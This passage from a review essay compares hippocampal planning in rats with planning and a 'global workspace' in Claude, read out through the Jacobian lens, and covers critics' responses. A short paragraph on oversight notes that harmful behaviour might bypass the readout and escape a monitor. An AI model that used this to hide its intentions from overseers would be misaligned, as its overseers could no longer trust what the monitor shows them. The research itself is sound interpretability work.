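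This evidence is still correlational. A stronger test is to disable the hippocampus and see what the animal can no longer do. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals could still take new routes to a goal that stayed in one place. So animals don't need hippocampal sequences for every new route, though they may need them when the goal moves. The type of sequence also matters. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* found that learned goals appeared in ripples, which are short bursts of activity, but not in theta sequences, which are ordered firing during movement.

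A sweep also doesn't reliably show what a rat has decided. Johnson and Redish's rats produced sweeps along more than one arm, so an observer who took the first sweep as the decision would sometimes predict the wrong turn. A slower signal may be a better guide. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that a rat's coming choice could be decoded from both brain areas while the rat was still on the track shared by all routes. In people, the destination may be easier to read than the route. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* found that activity patterns for routes to the same goal were more alike than patterns for routes that diverged, even though both kinds of route overlapped equally.

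### A network that chooses when to simulate

Thinking ahead takes time, so an animal or a person should do it only when it is likely to help. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) builds this trade-off into an artificial agent. At each point, the agent can either move or run a "rollout", in which it imagines a series of actions by sampling from its current habits. The result feeds back into the agent's network and can change what the agent does next.

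A rollout is worthwhile when it saves more time than it takes. In an invented example, each step takes 0.4 seconds and each rollout takes 0.1 seconds. An agent at a fork would pick the wrong corridor half the time, and each wrong choice would add six steps. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 6 × 0.4 = 1.2 seconds. If three rollouts would reliably identify the right corridor, they would take 0.3 seconds and save a net 0.9 seconds. If the agent can already see the goal one step away, the same rollouts would only waste time.

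The network learned, without being told, to simulate when planning helped. Jensen and colleagues use this to explain why people doing the same kind of navigation task pause longer before some moves than others. The imagined routes also resembled patterns of replay in rodents. Jensen and colleagues propose that the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in controlling behaviour, triggers replay in the hippocampus and uses the result to choose.

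The match with thinking times supports the idea that people weigh the benefit of planning against the time it takes. It is weaker evidence that they plan by running rollouts, since any efficient planner would pause longer when it had more to gain. The match with replay is more specific because it concerns the content of the simulation. But the designers built in the network's ability to run rollouts, and it learned only when and how to use them. The Sokoban network learned to extend routes across the board without any built-in simulation.

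Wimmer and colleagues found that replay increases when planning is more useful. This fits the model well, but they published the finding a year before the model, so it wasn't a test of a new prediction. A more demanding test would disrupt replay during a pause and check whether the animal's next move changes as the model predicts.

### Routes in language models

Early tests of route planning in language models gave poor results. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023), Momennejad and colleagues described networks of connected rooms to eight language models and asked them for routes. The models did well on some simple layouts, but on others they used connections that didn't exist or went round in loops. The researchers concluded that the models could not reliably plan from a cognitive map.

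That result no longer describes what language models can do. The maze agent described earlier usually chose a best move, although the map decoded from its activations was blurred. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the maze agent was given the layout square by square and chose only one move at a time. It may also have relied on working through the route in text, in which case its success is weak evidence of how far a model can plan without writing anything.

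### Content held before it is written

More direct evidence about unwritten plans comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study of several Claude models. Its main idea comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain conscious thought. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that mostly work without awareness, such as those that control balance or recognise faces. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. The person can then describe it, keep it in mind and reason with it. The workspace can hold only a little at a time, so information competes to enter it.

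Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has experiences. They ask whether some of its activations play a similar role, and they began by looking for activations that Claude could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the model's final layer, at that token and at later ones. In simplified notation, the estimate for layer ℓ is

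J_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final / ∂**h**_ℓ,

where the average covers many tokens in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual scoring step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt. The logit lens omits J_ℓ and so works less well in early layers.

Each word in the vocabulary gets its own direction in the activations. The J-space consists of the activations that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

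In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2 "in its head". Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in the text, so anyone who read only the output would have missed the calculation.

To test whether the model uses such content, the researchers swapped one word for another in its activations. If an activation has a value of 0.9 along the direction for "spider" and 0.1 along the direction for "ant", the swap exchanges the two values and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude then answered 6 instead of 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Across 50 questions with an unstated step like this, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

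The researchers also built probes for the unstated step without using the J-lens, then split each probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. The table shows how often swapping each part produced the predicted answer across 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer (%) |
|---|---|
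| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60 |
| The part of the probe inside the J-space | 61 |
| The rest of the probe | 28 |
| The rest of the probe, with the J-space values for that step held fixed | 6 |

Most of what the probe detected had little effect on the answer unless it passed through the J-space. Picking out the part of a readout that passes through the J-space could therefore help with a recurring problem in probe experiments, since the model is more likely to use that part.

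In one planning example, the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the line after "The soldier marched into the night," and Claude ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light". The earlier word "coming" had changed to "morning" to suit the new rhyme, as Hanna and Ameisen's strict definition of planning requires. But the researchers made the replacement at every token, so the result doesn't show that replacing the word at the start of the line caused these changes.

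The other example is closer to an agent's choice. Claude read a history of choices that ended with option A, learned that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to reply with one letter. At the prompt's final full stop, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these between the two prompts reversed both choices. Here, a readable strategy affected the action before the model had written anything.

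### Content that bypasses the J-space

Some information in the J-space has no effect on what the model is doing. Claude read passages in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, so the researchers couldn't tell from the readout alone which task depended on it.

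A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the J-space. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in roughly the right place, but the J-lens showed no number for the line length. The number appeared when the researchers asked Claude to state it.

To test more generally which abilities depend on the J-space, researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token in a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that required working out an unstated step fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams hardly changed. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

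An overseer might therefore use the J-lens to look for intentions that an agent hasn't written down, but a reassuring result wouldn't be enough to approve a tool call. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space if training had made it automatic. The lens also works less well for ideas that have no single-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, and the overseer has to notice that they belong together.

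### What critics say

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two neuroscientists who developed the modern version of workspace theory. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a landmark but lists several differences from the brain. In people, entry to the workspace is abrupt. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, brain activity either spreads widely and sustains itself, which they call ignition, or dies away. The draft they first read had not shown ignition in Claude. Language models also lack the loops that keep a thought active in the brain.

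Gurnee and colleagues responded with a new experiment in which they blended the input for two country names in different proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they usually settled on one country or the other. This resembles ignition but doesn't show a self-sustaining state.

Brains and models also differ in capacity. Most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. About 25 J-lens directions are active at once, but many are near-synonyms, and a later analysis estimated the number of separate ideas at about six.

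In the same collection, Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for reports and reasoning. They consider the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but aren't convinced. The strongest is that the stream coordinates separate specialised modules, as in the original theory, but the study did not find such modules. Butlin and colleagues also point out that the J-lens selects directions with large effects on later output, which could partly explain why so many parts of the network respond to them.

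Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, accepts that the J-lens reads a kind of working memory. He and two colleagues reproduced several of the results in Qwen 3.6 27B, but not those on poetry or arithmetic. They say their own error or the model's weaker ability could explain the failures. The poetry failure also fits the earlier rhyme experiments, in which Qwen models made little use of a plan at the line break.

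Others reject the comparison with consciousness. A LessWrong comment, *a global workspace in language models*, praises the new method but argues that the study found no separation between conscious-like and unconscious-like channels. The J-lens directions can indeed together span all of the model's activations, and the J-space is distinct only because it allows a few directions at a time. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects to relying on verbalizable representations and calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. The J-space's link to verbal reports is partly built in, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, but its effects on unstated reasoning aren't. Those effects are what matter for reading a plan, and they don't depend on whether Claude is conscious.

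### How far the analogy holds

"Planning" and "workspace" refer to different measurements in brains and in models. Researchers infer planning in a rat when a series of firing cells matches a route, and in Claude when editing one word changes an earlier one. These findings don't show that rats and Claude share an ability. Comparisons are safer when researchers give brains and models the same kind of test, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest several. For example, people can learn to connect two overlapping signals without being aware of the connection, but they need awareness if a second or two separates the signals. Gurnee's colleague Jack Lindsey devised a version of this test for Claude in which the first word of a list determined the last. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's predictions when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

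Even this test measures the gap in words for Claude and in seconds for people. A language model runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, and its activations stay the same if the software waits an hour before the next one, whereas a brain keeps changing. We therefore can't meaningfully say that the maze agent commits to a move earlier or later than a person does, but we can still compare the order of events. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, and neuroscientists can similarly look for intermediate steps before an answer. Human working memory fades within seconds, but a model can retrieve activations from much earlier tokens, so a plan that an overseer doesn't find at the latest token may still affect the action.

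Researchers have far better access to models than to brains. With an open model, they can record every activation, rerun the same moment and change one thing. Dehaene and Naccache say that swapping one thought for another "remains a dream for neuroscientists". A rat never faces the same choice twice in the same state, and even a recording of 250 neurons misses most of its hippocampus. A successful swap in Claude is therefore no evidence that a sweep controls a rat's choice, and a recording with no sweep doesn't show that the rat had no plan. Neuroscientists could still use models to check their methods, for example by applying a place-cell decoder to a small sample of units from the Sokoban network, where the plan is already known, and measuring how much of the plan it misses.

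Rats and Claude also learn differently. A rat learns a maze by moving through it, with a brain that evolved to find food and avoid danger. Claude learned largely from text by people, who often describe their plans. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems tend to develop a workspace under the right pressures. Text contains no brain activity for a model to copy, so the workspace must have developed during training. But because Claude learned from the products of human thought, its workspace is weak evidence that an unrelated system would develop one too. Networks that learn mainly from rewards are a better test, and the Sokoban network supports the more limited claim that learning to look ahead doesn't require human language.

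Different mechanisms can produce similar representations. The spiking network in *Recurrent Spiking Networks Solve Planning Tasks* takes the rat's current position and target as inputs and produces sequences like those Pfeiffer and Foster recorded. In *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory*, such sequences arise from a memory of the goal and the network's own dynamics, without any stored routes. Jensen and colleagues' agent samples one imagined action after another. We can't tell from the resemblance to replay which of these mechanisms, if any, the brain uses. Predicting where a rat or an agent will go doesn't require knowing the mechanism, as long as the decoder has worked on that system before. Changing the outcome is harder, because an edit that works in one system can fail in another, as happened with the rhymes in Gemma and Llama.
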